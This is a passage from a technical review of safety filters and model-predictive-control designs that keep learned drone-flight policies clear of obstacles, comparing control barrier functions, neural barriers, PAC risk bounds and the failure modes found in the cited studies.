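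The filtered policy also flew well among static obstacles in the real world. The researchers made ten flights at each of three speeds in four indoor courses. The drone completed every flight in the two easier courses. At 7 m/s, it completed nine of ten flights in one of the two hardest courses and eight of ten in the other.

### When the drone cannot brake hard enough

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* includes acceleration limits in the quadratic program. In its main test, a simulated drone was given the exact positions and sizes of three circular obstacles, and its planned path ran through two of them. When the acceleration limit was 0.75 m/s² or more, the filter always found a permitted command and the drone's body stayed at least the required 0.45 m from the obstacles.

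With an acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s², the program was infeasible at 352 recorded steps, meaning no available acceleration met all the conditions. At those steps, the simulation applied the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit. The drone went 1.415 m past the permitted boundary, which put its centre about 0.7 m inside an obstacle. This run also followed the planned path more closely than any of the safe runs, so accurate path-following does not show that a drone avoided obstacles.

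The study's safety theorem assumes without proof that the program always has a solution. For one obstacle, the filter can check this by comparing the greatest available acceleration away from the obstacle with the acceleration required. With several obstacles, the drone may be able to meet each obstacle's condition separately but not all of them together.

Mandaokar and Rinner try to avoid infeasible situations by acting earlier. Their filter enlarges the required clearance to cover latency, the obstacle's acceleration, and the time the drone takes to change its own acceleration. For the example drone, latency alone would add 0.5 m for the distance flown during the delay and 0.03 m for any acceleration. A separate early-warning program predicts many possible obstacle paths and activates the filter if the worst 5% would bring the obstacle too close.

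In 1,000 simulated runs with two approaching obstacles, the drone avoided a collision 82.5% of the time with the early warning and 34.9% of the time with a simpler trigger that checked the predicted distance at only one moment. In an easier scenario, the researchers gave the same early warning to their own filter, an MPC controller and two other CBF filters. All four avoided collisions in more than 99.6% of runs, so in these simulations the timing of the response mattered far more than the choice of filter.

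The real-world tests were limited to 15 flights, in which a Crazyflie drone avoided thrown objects and another drone while external cameras tracked both drones and the objects. The closest approach was 0.201 m between centres, just outside the 0.2 m limit.

### Combining hundreds of obstacle points

A laser scan of a forest contains many obstacle points, and a separate condition for each one can make the quadratic program slow or infeasible. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, combine the points into a single barrier with a soft minimum. In its simplest form, for barrier values b₁ to b_N, this is

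−(1/κ) × ln[exp(−κb₁) + … + exp(−κb_N)]

The smallest value contributes most to the sum, and the result never exceeds that value. For example, with κ = 20, two points with a value of 1 give a combined value of 0.97, and 400 such points give 0.70. The combined barrier is therefore more conservative when many points are about equally dangerous.

The filter uses the 400 nearest occupied voxels, each 20 cm wide, from a map built with laser readings. It corrects the drone's rotation rates and the rate at which thrust changes. It must avoid obstacles and also keep the thrust positive, because the rotors cannot pull the drone downwards. The researchers show that these two requirements conflict only when the combined obstacle lies exactly in the direction of thrust. Such states occupy zero volume in the space of possible states, and the drone can leave them by rotating. But the model sets no upper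 limit on thrust or rotation rates. Close to this alignment, a small rotation has little effect, so the filter may command a faster turn than a real drone can make.

The drone flew one test in an obstacle-filled hallway and one in a forest. In the hallway, a simple controller commanded it to fly forward at 1 m/s regardless of what was ahead. The drone passed the obstacles and hovered at a dead end. In the forest, a human operator tried to crash the drone, and the filter prevented every collision. The combined barrier value fell slightly below zero in the hallway and often did so in the forest, where there was a light wind, so the condition in the proof did not always hold. The drone still kept the required distance from every mapped point in both flights.

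### Correcting thrust and torque

A safety filter that approves an acceleration relies on a lower-level controller to produce it by tilting the drone. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety proof then applies to a simplified model of the drone rather than the real one. A large commanded acceleration may require a tilt that the lower-level controller cannot reach safely.

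Their filter corrects total thrust and the torques that rotate the drone. Torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt and therefore the acceleration, so torque first appears in the fourth derivative of B. Thrust appears in the second, so the researchers treat thrust as part of the drone's state and command its second derivative. All four commands then appear in the same condition. The filter still has to solve only a quadratic program, which the drone's onboard computer does 250 times a second.

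Liu and colleagues recorded no collisions in 300 simulated flights. The drone reached its goal in 88 of 100 flights among 12 obstacles, 84 among 20 and 89 among 28. In the other 39 flights, it stopped at the boundary of an obstacle and stayed there. The results support the method but do not show how much the more detailed model helped, because the researchers did not fly an acceleration-level filter in the same scenes. The filter also had every obstacle's position and size, and it kept the drone well away by adding three times the drone's radius to each obstacle.

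The drone also completed three real flights without a collision, with an external camera system measuring its position. The lowest barrier value, 0.00311, puts the drone's centre at most about 5 mm outside the enlarged boundary for obstacles at least 0.3 m in radius. Liu and colleagues say that this value corresponds to a distance of about 5.5 cm, but B is a difference between squared distances, not a distance.

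### Learning which commands are dangerous

Engineers can also train a network to calculate the barrier directly from sensor readings. Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues did this in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), using 32 laser distances from a horizontal scan, for a drone limited to 2 m/s² of acceleration. Their filter needs no map. If a new scan gives a positive barrier value, the filter uses that scan. Otherwise, it keeps using the last scan that gave a positive value and estimates how far the drone has moved since.

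The researchers prove that this switching keeps the drone safe if the network has learned a valid barrier for every possible scan, but their measurements show that it has not. On new scans, the network wrongly marked 0.084% of the obstacle states as safe by giving them a positive value. Its barrier value fell faster than the rule allows in 1.133% of all sampled states. The filter also applies the barrier condition only as a soft constraint.

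The filter still prevented most collisions. In each of nine simulated settings, the drone made 1,000 flights with a constant command to accelerate forward, which would always have caused a crash without the filter. With no delay, the drone avoided a collision in 97.0% to 99.7% of flights, depending on the number of pillars and the sensor noise. With a delay of 0.1 s, roughly the latency of the example drone, it avoided a collision in 95.0% to 98.3%. The rates were lowest with only three pillars, perhaps because the drone had more room to gain speed.

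The safety program in *SIGN* predicts the probability of a collision instead of calculating a barrier. Its inputs are 16 distances from the middle strip of a depth image and the command the drone is about to carry out. Yan and colleagues found that training only on whether a collision occurred gave poor predictions, because the predicted probability did not rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle. They therefore mixed in a second training target that rises gradually as the distance shrinks. It is 0.12 at 1.5 m, 0.5 at the chosen safe distance of 0.9 m, and 0.73 at 0.6 m.

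When the predicted probability exceeds 0.5, the program changes the command. The researchers first followed the gradient of the prediction, which gives the direction that reduces the risk fastest, but successive corrections could swing the drone left and then right. They replaced this method with fixed steps that slow the drone and turn it towards the clearer side. If the risk is still too high after five steps, the drone stops moving forward and rotates on the spot.

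With this rule, the drone reached its goal without a collision in 87 of 90 simulated flights around poles, and the program corrected 12.7% of commands. The three failures came mainly from inaccurate predictions that delayed the response. Sideways drift also made collisions more likely while the drone rotated. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s in these tests, so they provide little evidence about faster flight.

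### Building the filter into the network

A filter can also form the last layers of the policy's neural network, so that training takes its corrections into account. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) presents such a layer for a simulated drone flying through mazes. A planner with a map covers the route with overlapping cells, each limiting position and velocity together. The accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell form an ellipse.

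The layer starts at the centre of this ellipse and moves towards the network's proposed acceleration in ten small steps. A penalty that grows near the edge and a limit on step size keep every step inside the ellipse. The result may not be the nearest safe command, but the researchers prove a bound on the difference. In one test, using ten steps instead of one cut the average difference from 1.4 to 0.1 m/s². The policy and its safety layer take 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor.

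The layer prevented every collision even when the network was untrained, although no flight reached the goal. Without the layer, every flight by the untrained network hit a wall. In a later test on 72 mazes, a trained policy without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all of these collisions but reduced the number of flights that reached the goal.

The proof covers motion without disturbances. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated sideways gusts, some flights left their cells even though the layer's commands were inside the ellipse.

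The table compares what each method has to know and what its proof covers.

| Method | What it has to know | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | nearest obstacle point in view; drone's velocity | distance from that point, if the drone starts in the certified set and can carry out every correction |
| *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* | exact positions and sizes of obstacles; drone's position and velocity | distance from all of them, while the program has a solution |
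| Mandaokar and Rinner | obstacles' tracked motion and its uncertainty; latency and acceleration limits | distance over a short period with a chosen probability, if the assumed limits are correct |
| Harms and colleagues, composite barrier | local map; drone's full motion and thrust | distance from mapped points, without realistic limits on thrust and rotation |
| Liu and colleagues | positions and sizes of obstacles; drone's full motion, mass and resistance to rotation | distance for a detailed model of the drone, while the program has a solution |
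| Harms and colleagues, neural barrier | laser scan; drone's velocity | nothing for the trained network, which does not fully meet the theorem's assumption |
| Yan and colleagues | depth image; proposed command | no proof |
| Findeisen and colleagues | map and planned cells; drone's position and velocity | motion inside mapped free space, without gusts or model errors |

### Drones that stop and stay stopped

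A filter can keep a drone safe without getting it to its goal. Suppose the example drone hovers 0.6 m from a tree and the policy commands it to accelerate straight towards it. B and the velocity are both zero, so the condition allows any acceleration that does not point towards the tree. The closest permitted command is zero acceleration, so the drone keeps hovering and never goes round the tree if the policy repeats the same command. The 39 unsuccessful simulated flights in Liu and colleagues' study ended in this kind of deadlock.

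Findeisen and colleagues found that training a policy with the filter can help it reach its goal. They trained policies on 10,000 examples and flew each version 108 times through narrow mazes. A policy trained without the filter reached the goal in 90 flights, and adding the filter afterwards reduced this to 60. A policy trained with the filter reached the goal in 102. In one case, the filter cancelled the acceleration proposed by the policy trained without it, and the drone stopped. The laser scan then stayed the same, so the policy repeated its command. In the same position, the policy trained with the filter proposed a different sideways acceleration and the drone kept moving.

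This advantage disappeared with more data. With about 83,000 examples, the policy trained without the layer reached the goal in 102 flights once the researchers added the layer, compared with 96 for the policy trained with it. Training with the layer can also make a policy depend on it. When the researchers switched the layer off, the policy trained with it on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 6 of 108 flights, while the one trained without it had no collisions.

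Rotating the drone on the spot, as in *SIGN*, gives the policy a new view and may lead it to choose another route. A predictive safety filter uses model predictive control to check a short manoeuvre instead of a single command, but this takes more computation.

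## Combining a learned policy with model predictive control

A CBF filter can stop the example drone from hitting a tree, but it cannot plan a route around it. Model predictive control (MPC) can plan a route and apply the distance rule to every position in it, but the plan doesn't account for anything beyond its horizon. At 5 m/s with a 1 s horizon, the plan covers only the next 5 m, so the example drone may fly into a semicircle of trees because that brings it closer to its goal. A policy can learn to avoid such traps, but it cannot enforce the distance rule.

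Methods for combining a learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) differ in what the network supplies to MPC. That choice determines where the safe distance enters the calculation and whether it is a hard or a soft constraint.

### Checking the policy's command against a plan

In a predictive safety filter, the policy flies the drone and MPC checks each command. MPC searches for a plan that starts with a command as close as possible to the policy's and ends with the drone stopped or in another safe state. The safe distance is a hard constraint on every position in the plan. If a plan that meets these conditions can start with the policy's own command, the drone carries out that command unchanged.

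A drone that plans its whole stop can fly closer to a tree than the CBF filter's conservative certified set would allow. Full braking from 5 m/s takes 0.83 s, so a 1 s plan can include the complete stop. Braking from 7 m/s takes 1.17 s, so a 1 s plan would end with the drone still moving. Engineers then have to lengthen the horizon or require the plan to end with enough room left to finish braking.

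Wind and errors in the model can push the drone off its plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter (2021) allows for this by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) note in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* that this can make a robot overly cautious, and that engineers had not yet applied the filter to robots that navigate by their own sensors. Like a CBF filter, the predictive filter can also leave the drone hovering in front of an obstacle.

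### Choosing a waypoint or a manoeuvre

A network can instead choose a waypoint ahead of the drone and leave MPC to plan the flight there. MPC alone then enforces the safe distance, as either a hard or a soft constraint. With a hard constraint, a badly chosen waypoint may delay the drone but should not bring it too close to an obstacle. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to choose waypoints for quadrotors in corridors with dead ends. According to Polevoy and colleagues, these methods often cannot handle fast manoeuvres that change what the camera sees, because they plan the route and the manoeuvre separately.

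The network can also choose between complete manoeuvres. *VLM-MPPI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that takes text and images as input, to make this choice. Six MPPI planners run side by side, each with its own cost function. One looks for the shortest path, one stays in the middle of the free space, one keeps left, one keeps right, one flies high and one, called Aggressive, flies fast. Each planner simulates 128 command sequences and produces a new path 20 times a second. The program draws the six paths in different colours on the drone's camera image, and the model picks the one that best fits a written instruction.

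The vision-language model is too slow to control the drone directly. While the model processes a query, the drone keeps flying the last manoeuvre chosen. The program queries the model about paths that start from where the drone is expected to be when the response arrives.

The paper describes the safe distance as a hard constraint and the six paths as collision-free by construction. But in the formula, the collision term is one of three costs added together, and MPPI averages its samples, so the formula alone does not guarantee either property. The Aggressive planner uses a smaller margin than the standard one, so the model's choice affects how close the drone may fly to obstacles.

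In a simulated indoor scene, with five flights per manoeuvre, the drone averaged 1.27 m/s with the Aggressive manoeuvre, 1.06 m/s when taking the shortest path and 0.97 m/s when keeping to the middle of the free space. It completed every task in simulation and in a real space of 7 by 4 m, but its simulated speeds were well below those of the fastest learned policies.

### Setting the weights of the cost

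In actor-critic MPC, a network called the actor sets the weights of the cost that MPC minimises. A second network, the critic, estimates how well the flight will go in the long run, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor.

For one coordinate x, the cost has the form Qx² + Px, which is lowest at x = −P/(2Q). If x is the example drone's distance to the left of its original line and the actor outputs Q = 1 and P = −2, the MPC target is 1 m to the left. With Q = 10 and P = −20, the target is the same, but the penalty for missing it is ten times as large. The actor can therefore set both the target and how strictly MPC follows it.

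As Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) explain in *CA-AC-MPC*, the only constraints on this calculation in the standard design are the drone's equations of motion and the limits on its commands, so it does not include a safe distance. An engineer can penalise collisions during training, but if the actor sets a target too close to a tree, MPC will fly the drone there. Their own contribution was to make the calculation 10 to 100 times faster in simulated drone racing by reorganising it for a graphics processor.

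Obstacles are hard to add because the fast solvers in these controllers need convex constraints, and the free space around an obstacle is not convex. For example, the point halfway between two safe positions on opposite sides of a tree trunk can be inside the trunk. Training also requires calculating how a small change in the weights would change the command, and that relationship can change abruptly when a plan reaches the edge of a constraint.

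In *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026) avoid the abrupt change by replacing each constraint with a smooth penalty, γ ln(1 + eʰ), where h is positive when the plan breaks the constraint. If h is a distance in metres, going from satisfying the constraint by 10 cm to breaking it by 10 cm raises the penalty only from 0.64γ to 0.74γ. The constraint is therefore soft and has little effect unless γ is large. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, disturbances do not grow as the flight continues. But they analyse only states in which the penalties are inactive, so the proof does not guarantee any distance from an obstacle.

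### AC-SMPC: actor-critic MPC with obstacles

*AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) handles obstacles by representing them and the robot as polygons and placing a straight line between the robot and each obstacle. At each moment in the plan, every corner of the obstacle must be on one side of the line and every corner of the robot on the other, at least the required distance from the line. The space on one side of a line is convex, so a fast solver can handle the constraint. Similar constraints keep the robot inside its workspace.

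The right place for each line depends on where the robot will be. The controller therefore predicts a rough path, places the lines to suit it, and then improves the path while keeping the lines fixed. It also replaces the equations for the robot's movement and rotation with linear approximations, and adds an extra margin to cover the resulting error.

Several of these constraints may conflict, so the controller treats them as soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty, but only up to a hard limit. If the total margin were 15 cm and the limit 10 cm, for example, every plan would still have to leave a gap of at least 5 cm.

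Wu and colleagues tested the method on wheeled robots moving among obstacles in narrow spaces. The simulated robot reached its goal in all 20 trials. When they replaced the constraints with a collision penalty, it failed in all 20, each time by hitting an obstacle or crossing a boundary. When they kept the constraints but did not let the controller break them, the controller's optimization problem became infeasible in 14 of 20 trials, although the robot hit nothing.

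Learning the weights mainly helped the robot get through moving gaps without waiting. In 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting states, the robot reached its goal in 35% of runs with fixed weights and 100% with learned ones. In four other simulated cases, AC-SMPC and an MPPI controller both always arrived safely, but AC-SMPC took 6.35 s on average and MPPI took 13.15 s.

These results may not carry over to fast drones. The controller used the obstacles' true future motion over its horizon, and in the real tests the obstacles were robots that shared their positions. Each update took 185 milliseconds on the robot's computer, during which the example drone would fly 0.92 m.

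### Estimating the cost beyond the horizon

A network can also estimate the cost of the rest of the journey from the last position in each MPC plan. MPC adds this estimate to the costs within its horizon, so a plan that ends inside a semicircle of trees gets a high cost even if the trees that close it off are beyond the horizon.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use such an estimate in *Safety Meets Speed* to shorten the horizon from 30 steps to 3, which makes the calculation much faster. They trained the network on plans from the 30-step version. A second network adjusts the estimate if the drone's mass or other properties change.

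The safe distance stays in MPC as a hard constraint, written as a discrete control barrier function (CBF). The drone's remaining distance to this limit may shrink by at most 30% per step. If it is 1 m now, it must be at least 0.7 m after one step, 0.49 m after two and 0.34 m after three.

The researchers ran the controller on a Jetson Nano, a small computer suitable for drones, connected to a simulated quadrotor among six spheres. They tested 10,000 states within 0.5 m of the spheres. The controller kept the drone safe in all of them, while a network trained to replace MPC entirely did so in only 50%. Tests on a larger computer show that the constraint, rather than the cost estimate, kept the drone safe. MPC with a three-step horizon and no network was also safe in every state, although it flew a much worse route.

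The controller took 9.6 milliseconds per command on the Jetson Nano, compared with 2.2 seconds for MPC with the full horizon. Some of this 200-fold speedup came from the Jetson's graphics processor, since the speedup on the larger computer was only 20-fold. The controllers received the exact positions of the obstacles, so the tests do not cover sensing errors.

### Guidance from a policy with a limit on risk

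Polevoy and colleagues use a policy to draft each plan and a critic to estimate the cost beyond the planning horizon. Their controller also limits the probability that the plan will violate a constraint. They flew it on a fixed-wing model aircraft with an 81 cm wingspan. Such an aircraft cannot reliably stop and turn around in a trap, so it has to avoid entering one.

The researchers first train three networks in simulation. The policy chooses commands from the aircraft's motion and a depth image, the critic estimates the remaining cost, and the third network predicts what the depth image will look like from a position farther along the path. In flight, the controller repeats the following steps every 0.1 s:

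1. The policy chooses a command, and a model of the aircraft predicts where it will lead. The third network predicts the depth image from there, and the policy uses it to choose the next command. This continues for 11 steps, or 1.1 s. If the draft breaks a constraint, the controller starts from its previous plan instead.
2. The controller draws 1,024 random variations on the plan and simulates each one, with disturbances that match the model's measured errors.
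3. It adds up the cost of each simulated path, including the critic's estimate for the rest of the journey, and records whether the path breaks a constraint.
4. From these results, it calculates upper bounds on the average cost and on the probability of breaking a constraint. Each bound holds with 95% confidence.
5. It adjusts the plan to lower the bounds. The bound on the probability must be at most 10%, and the expected cost of the remaining journey must be lower at the end of the plan than at the start.
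6. The aircraft flies the first 0.1 s of the plan.

The main constraint is that the aircraft must stay at least 0.6 m from every observed obstacle point. Half the wingspan is 0.41 m, which leaves a margin of about 0.19 m. The aircraft must also stay below 7 m/s and within a permitted range of heights. The 10% limit is hard, but an accepted plan may still break the 0.6 m constraint with a small probability.

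Obstacles can leave the camera's view when the aircraft turns, so the controller keeps a short history of depth images. If a planned position is outside the latest image, the controller checks up to ten earlier images, taken 0.1 s apart, starting with the most recent. These images cover about one second, and the controller doesn't need a map. The images are only 16 by 12 pixels, so each pixel covers about 0.7 m at a distance of 6 m. That was enough for the test obstacles, which were 0.4 to 0.8 m wide, but the researchers note that the controller could miss thin ones.

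### How the statistical bound works

PAC in the method's name stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of bound that holds with a chosen confidence. For one set of M simulated paths, the bound on the probability of breaking a constraint is

p + αd + ln(1/δ)/(αM)

Here p is the probability estimated from the simulated paths, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, set to 5%. The term d is at least ½ and grows if the final plan differs from the ones the controller simulated. The constant α balances the last two terms, and the controller sets it to make the bound as low as possible.

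Even if none of the 1,024 simulated paths breaks a constraint, the best possible α gives a bound of 7.6%, so the 10% limit allows only a small estimated risk. If the controller only had to assess one fixed plan, a simpler calculation would give a bound of 0.3%. The controller needs the looser bound because it uses the same simulations to choose a new plan.

### What the policy and the constraint each contribute

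An earlier version of the method was tested on a simulated model car with lidar, which had to stay at least 0.5 m from every observed point. The table shows what each part of the method contributed in 100 scenes with scattered obstacles and 100 with traps.

| Controller | Scattered: reached goal | Scattered: broke constraint | Traps: reached goal | Traps: broke constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 90% | 7% | 82% | 16% |
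| MPPI with the critic | 70% | 23% | 55% | 36% |
| PAC-NMPC without networks | 76% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| PAC-NMPC with a map and route planner | 89% | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| PAC-NMPC with the critic | 97% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

Without networks, PAC-NMPC never broke a constraint but often got stuck. Adding the critic mostly solved that problem. MPPI, which used the same critic but only penalised unsafe paths, often broke constraints. The version with a map sometimes planned a route through obstacles it had not yet detected.

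Tests with the real car in 20 layouts gave similar results. The policy alone reached the goal in 85% of them and violated a constraint in the rest, while the policy combined with model predictive control reached the goal in 95% and violated no constraints.

### Results on the fixed-wing aircraft

The researchers then tested the full method on the fixed-wing aircraft in 100 simulated rooms like those used in training, with vertical cylinders arranged in semicircular traps. For a harder test, they added a horizontal bar to each room, a type of obstacle absent from training. They also flew the real aircraft in ten layouts. A flight succeeded if the aircraft reached the goal without breaking the obstacle constraint, so some failures may have been near misses rather than crashes.

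| Controller | Familiar obstacles | With horizontal bar | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 81% | 46% | 40% |
| PAC-NMPC with a map and route planner | 85% | 76% | 40% |
| PAC-NMPC with the policy and critic | 90% | 76% | 80% |

The tests with the horizontal bar provide the strongest evidence for the combination. In the familiar rooms, the combination beat the policy by nine flights in 100, which could be chance. With the bar, it won by 30 flights, far too many to be chance. The best mapping version, which avoids routes through unseen space, succeeded just as often with the bar, but the combination's successful flights had a 30% lower average cost. With only the depth-image history and no networks or map, PAC-NMPC succeeded in 52% of the familiar rooms.

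The real flights support the same conclusion, but four successes against eight is a small sample. False obstacles may also have hurt the mapping version's results, because camera noise stayed in its map. External cameras measured the aircraft's position and a laptop on the ground ran the controller, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with drifting position estimates or on a small onboard computer.

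The combination depends heavily on the networks working well together. When the researchers started each search from the previous plan instead of the policy's draft, the success rate in the familiar rooms fell from 90% to 3%. They suggest that the critic learned mainly from the policy's own flights and gave poor estimates elsewhere.

Replacing the image-predicting network with a geometric calculation reduced the success rate to 11%. In a separate test of predicted images, the calculation came within 25% of the correct depth for 13% of pixels, compared with 92% for the network. The car did not need either addition, perhaps because it moved in two dimensions and its lidar covered every direction.

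The method also makes the size of the collision penalty in training less critical. Polevoy and colleagues trained 13 policies for a simple simulated car, each with a different penalty. Combined with model predictive control, the policies succeeded at lower penalties than they did alone.

### A bound per plan is not a bound per flight

The bound applies only to the next 1.1 s of flight. If a flight consists of fifty separate periods, each with a 5% bound and independent risks, the chance of breaking a constraint at least once could be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With the fixed-wing controller's 10% limit, it could be above 99%.

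These figures show how weak the bound is, but they don't predict how often the aircraft will break a constraint, because the true risk of each plan may be far below its bound. The plans also overlap, since the aircraft flies only the first 0.1 s of each before replanning with a new image. A 30 m test flight at 6 m/s lasts only five seconds, or about five periods, for which the same calculation allows a risk of 41%. The combination failed in 10% of the familiar rooms.

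To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over fifty periods, a controller could limit the risk in each period to 0.02%. This works even if the risks are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances for each period. But with the formula above, a bound of 0.02% would require about 150 million simulated paths for each plan instead of 1,024.

The bound also depends on the model and the sensor. In the simulated car tests, the risk measured in fresh simulations exceeded its bound in only 0.34% of planning cycles. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but the fresh simulations used the same model of the car. If the model underestimates wind, or the camera misses an obstacle, the true risk can exceed the bound.

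### Learning the distance to obstacles

A network can also supply the obstacle model for MPC. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (Jacquet, Harms and Alexis, 2025) uses two networks to turn a single depth image into a signed distance field. The first reduces the image to 128 numbers. The second uses those numbers to estimate the distance from any position in view to the nearest visible surface. It treats hidden space, and everything beyond 5 m, as solid. MPC can use these distances, as it would those from a map, to keep its planned path away from obstacles.

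MPC plans 1.5 s ahead and requires the estimated distance at each planned position to be at least the drone's radius plus a margin of 0.1 to 0.3 m, depending on the test. The plan must also stay within the camera's view and end with enough room to brake. The researchers prove that if a safe plan exists, another will exist on the next cycle, because the drone can always finish by braking. The proof assumes that the estimated distances are correct and that no new image arrives.

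They write the distance rule as a hard constraint but implement it as a soft one, so that the controller still has a solution after a noisy measurement or a new image. With the weights from their main simulations, ignoring a 2 m/s speed command adds a penalty of 20 to a planned step, while coming 10 cm too close adds 20.2. The controller may therefore give up some of the margin to keep moving.

The margin also has to cover errors in the network's distance estimates. On 30,000 images from an unfamiliar dataset, the typical error was 9.1 cm. If these errors followed an unbiased Gaussian distribution, the network would overestimate the distance by more than 10 cm at about 14% of positions. In the simulated flights, however, the network usually underestimated distances, which is safer.

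The network's accuracy mattered most in narrow gaps. In one test, the simulated drone needed 0.70 m to pass between pillars, and the smallest gaps were 0.75 m. The table gives the share of 200 flights that reached the goal at a target speed of 2 m/s.

| Network | 90° view | 130° view | 360° view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 77% | 88% | 21.5% |
| Larger | 95% | 100% | 100% |

With a 360° view, the smaller network's blurring made gaps appear closed, and the drone ran out of time in 78% of flights. With a 90° view, the drone was more likely to crash, partly because the rule about staying in view was also soft and the drone sometimes drifted sideways into pillars it could not see. The larger network greatly reduced both problems but increased average planning time from 8.5 to 15.2 milliseconds. Thin obstacles remained difficult, and adding 20 of them to scenes with mixed shapes raised the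 smaller network's crash rate from 5.5% to 13%.

Jacquet and colleagues also compared their method with three others that avoid obstacles without a map, including a version of EGO-Planner. In 32 simulated scenes at 2 m/s, theirs was the only one with no collisions.

Like other methods that use only the latest image, this one tolerates some drift in the position estimate. The table shows how many of ten simulated flights succeeded as the drift increased and the images became less frequent.

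| Drift over 10 m of flight | 30 images a second | 10 images a second | 1 image a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| about 5% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| about 10% | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| about 15% | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Common camera-based positioning systems drift by 1–2%, so the method should have some margin at normal image rates. With a slower sensor, the error has more time to grow between images.

The researchers also flew a real drone in three forest tests. In the first, it used a depth camera and flew through 12 m of trees at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. In the other two, it used lidar while an operator tried to steer it into the trees. Its position estimate drifted by 3% in one of these. The drone avoided the trees in all three tests by flying round them or stopping.

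### What speaks for each design

The table shows how each design treats the safe distance.

| Design | What the network supplies | Where the safe distance enters | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | a command | every planned position | hard |
| VLM-MPPI | a choice of manoeuvre | the cost of each path | soft in the formula |
| Standard actor-critic MPC | cost weights | training only | not enforced in flight |
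| Marino and colleagues | cost weights | a smooth penalty | soft |
| AC-SMPC | cost weights | lines between robot and obstacles | soft up to a cap |
| Wang and colleagues | cost beyond the horizon | a CBF condition at each step | hard |
| RL-guided PAC-NMPC | a draft plan and the cost beyond the horizon | observed obstacle points | hard limit on the probability of a violation |
| Jacquet and colleagues | distances to obstacles | every planned position | soft in practice |

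The success rates do not show which method is best, because the tests used very different vehicles, speeds and obstacles. The choice of method depends more on what the drone lacks. If it already has a policy that flies well, a predictive safety filter is the simplest addition, since it needs no retraining and does not change safe commands. A network that is too slow to fly the drone directly can choose waypoints or manoeuvres instead, and engineers can easily inspect its choices.

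Learned cost weights are most useful when timing matters, such as when racing or flying through a gap between moving obstacles. For flight near obstacles, AC-SMPC is a better starting point than the standard design, but it still needs testing on drones. An estimate of the cost beyond the horizon suits a drone with a small computer, if the drone can locate obstacles accurately.

RL-guided PAC-NMPC has the best evidence that it can handle unfamiliar obstacles, and it is the only one of these designs that calculates an upper bound on the risk of each plan. It also needs the most computing power and three networks that work well together. Learned distances are the better choice for a slower drone with an unreliable position estimate, because they need no map and the method ran on the drone's own computer in a real forest.

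## How the combination still fails, and how to tell

A drone that combines a learned policy with MPC can still hit a tree, for example because the camera missed the tree, or because the controller detected it but found no way around it. These crashes can look the same, so engineers tell them apart using the flight log, a time-stamped record of sensor readings, plans and commands.

### When no plan meets the constraints

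MPC with hard constraints becomes infeasible when an obstacle appears too close, or when an aggressive policy flies the drone towards a known obstacle too fast to stop in time. The log then records that the solver, the program that searches for a plan, failed.

Suppose the example drone rounds a trunk at 5 m/s and a second trunk comes into view 2.5 m from its centre. The stopping rule requires 3.18 m.

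| Time | Distance from centre to bark | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s | The second trunk comes into view |
| 0.10 s | 2.0 m | 5 m/s | MPC finds no permitted plan, and the drone starts full braking |
| 0.46 s | 0.6 m | 2.9 m/s | The drone crosses the safe distance |
| 0.58 s | 0.3 m | 2.1 m/s | The drone hits the trunk |

Swerving would not prevent the collision either. The drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, which takes about 86 ms, and it flies another 43 cm in that time. Without this delay, accelerating sideways at 6 m/s² immediately after the latency would let its body clear a 0.4 m thick trunk by about 2 cm.

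A fallback manoeuvre still makes the crash much less severe. If the drone follows its old plan for another 0.1 s before braking, it hits the trunk at 3.3 m/s, and if it does so for 0.2 s, it hits at 4.1 m/s. Karhunen and colleagues' forest drone, which kept following old commands when MPC failed, had no fallback. If the drone had rounded the first trunk at 4.5 m/s or less, it would have stopped before touching the second. Keeping its safe distance as well would have required 4.2 m/s or less.

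MPC can also fail when its target changes suddenly, even without obstacles. In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) simulated a quadrotor whose target position jumped abruptly, as it might when a policy switches which side of a tree to pass. When MPC failed, a simple feedback formula took over. With one version of this fallback, the drone completed the manoeuvre only if MPC received the target's future positions, modelled the motors' delay and had much less thrust available. These were single runs, so they show that the choice of fallback matters but not which choice is best.

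### Keeping a way to stop

Engineers can avoid many infeasible situations by requiring every plan to include a stop within space the sensors have found clear. *Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (Saccani and Fagiano, 2021) does this by planning two paths at once.

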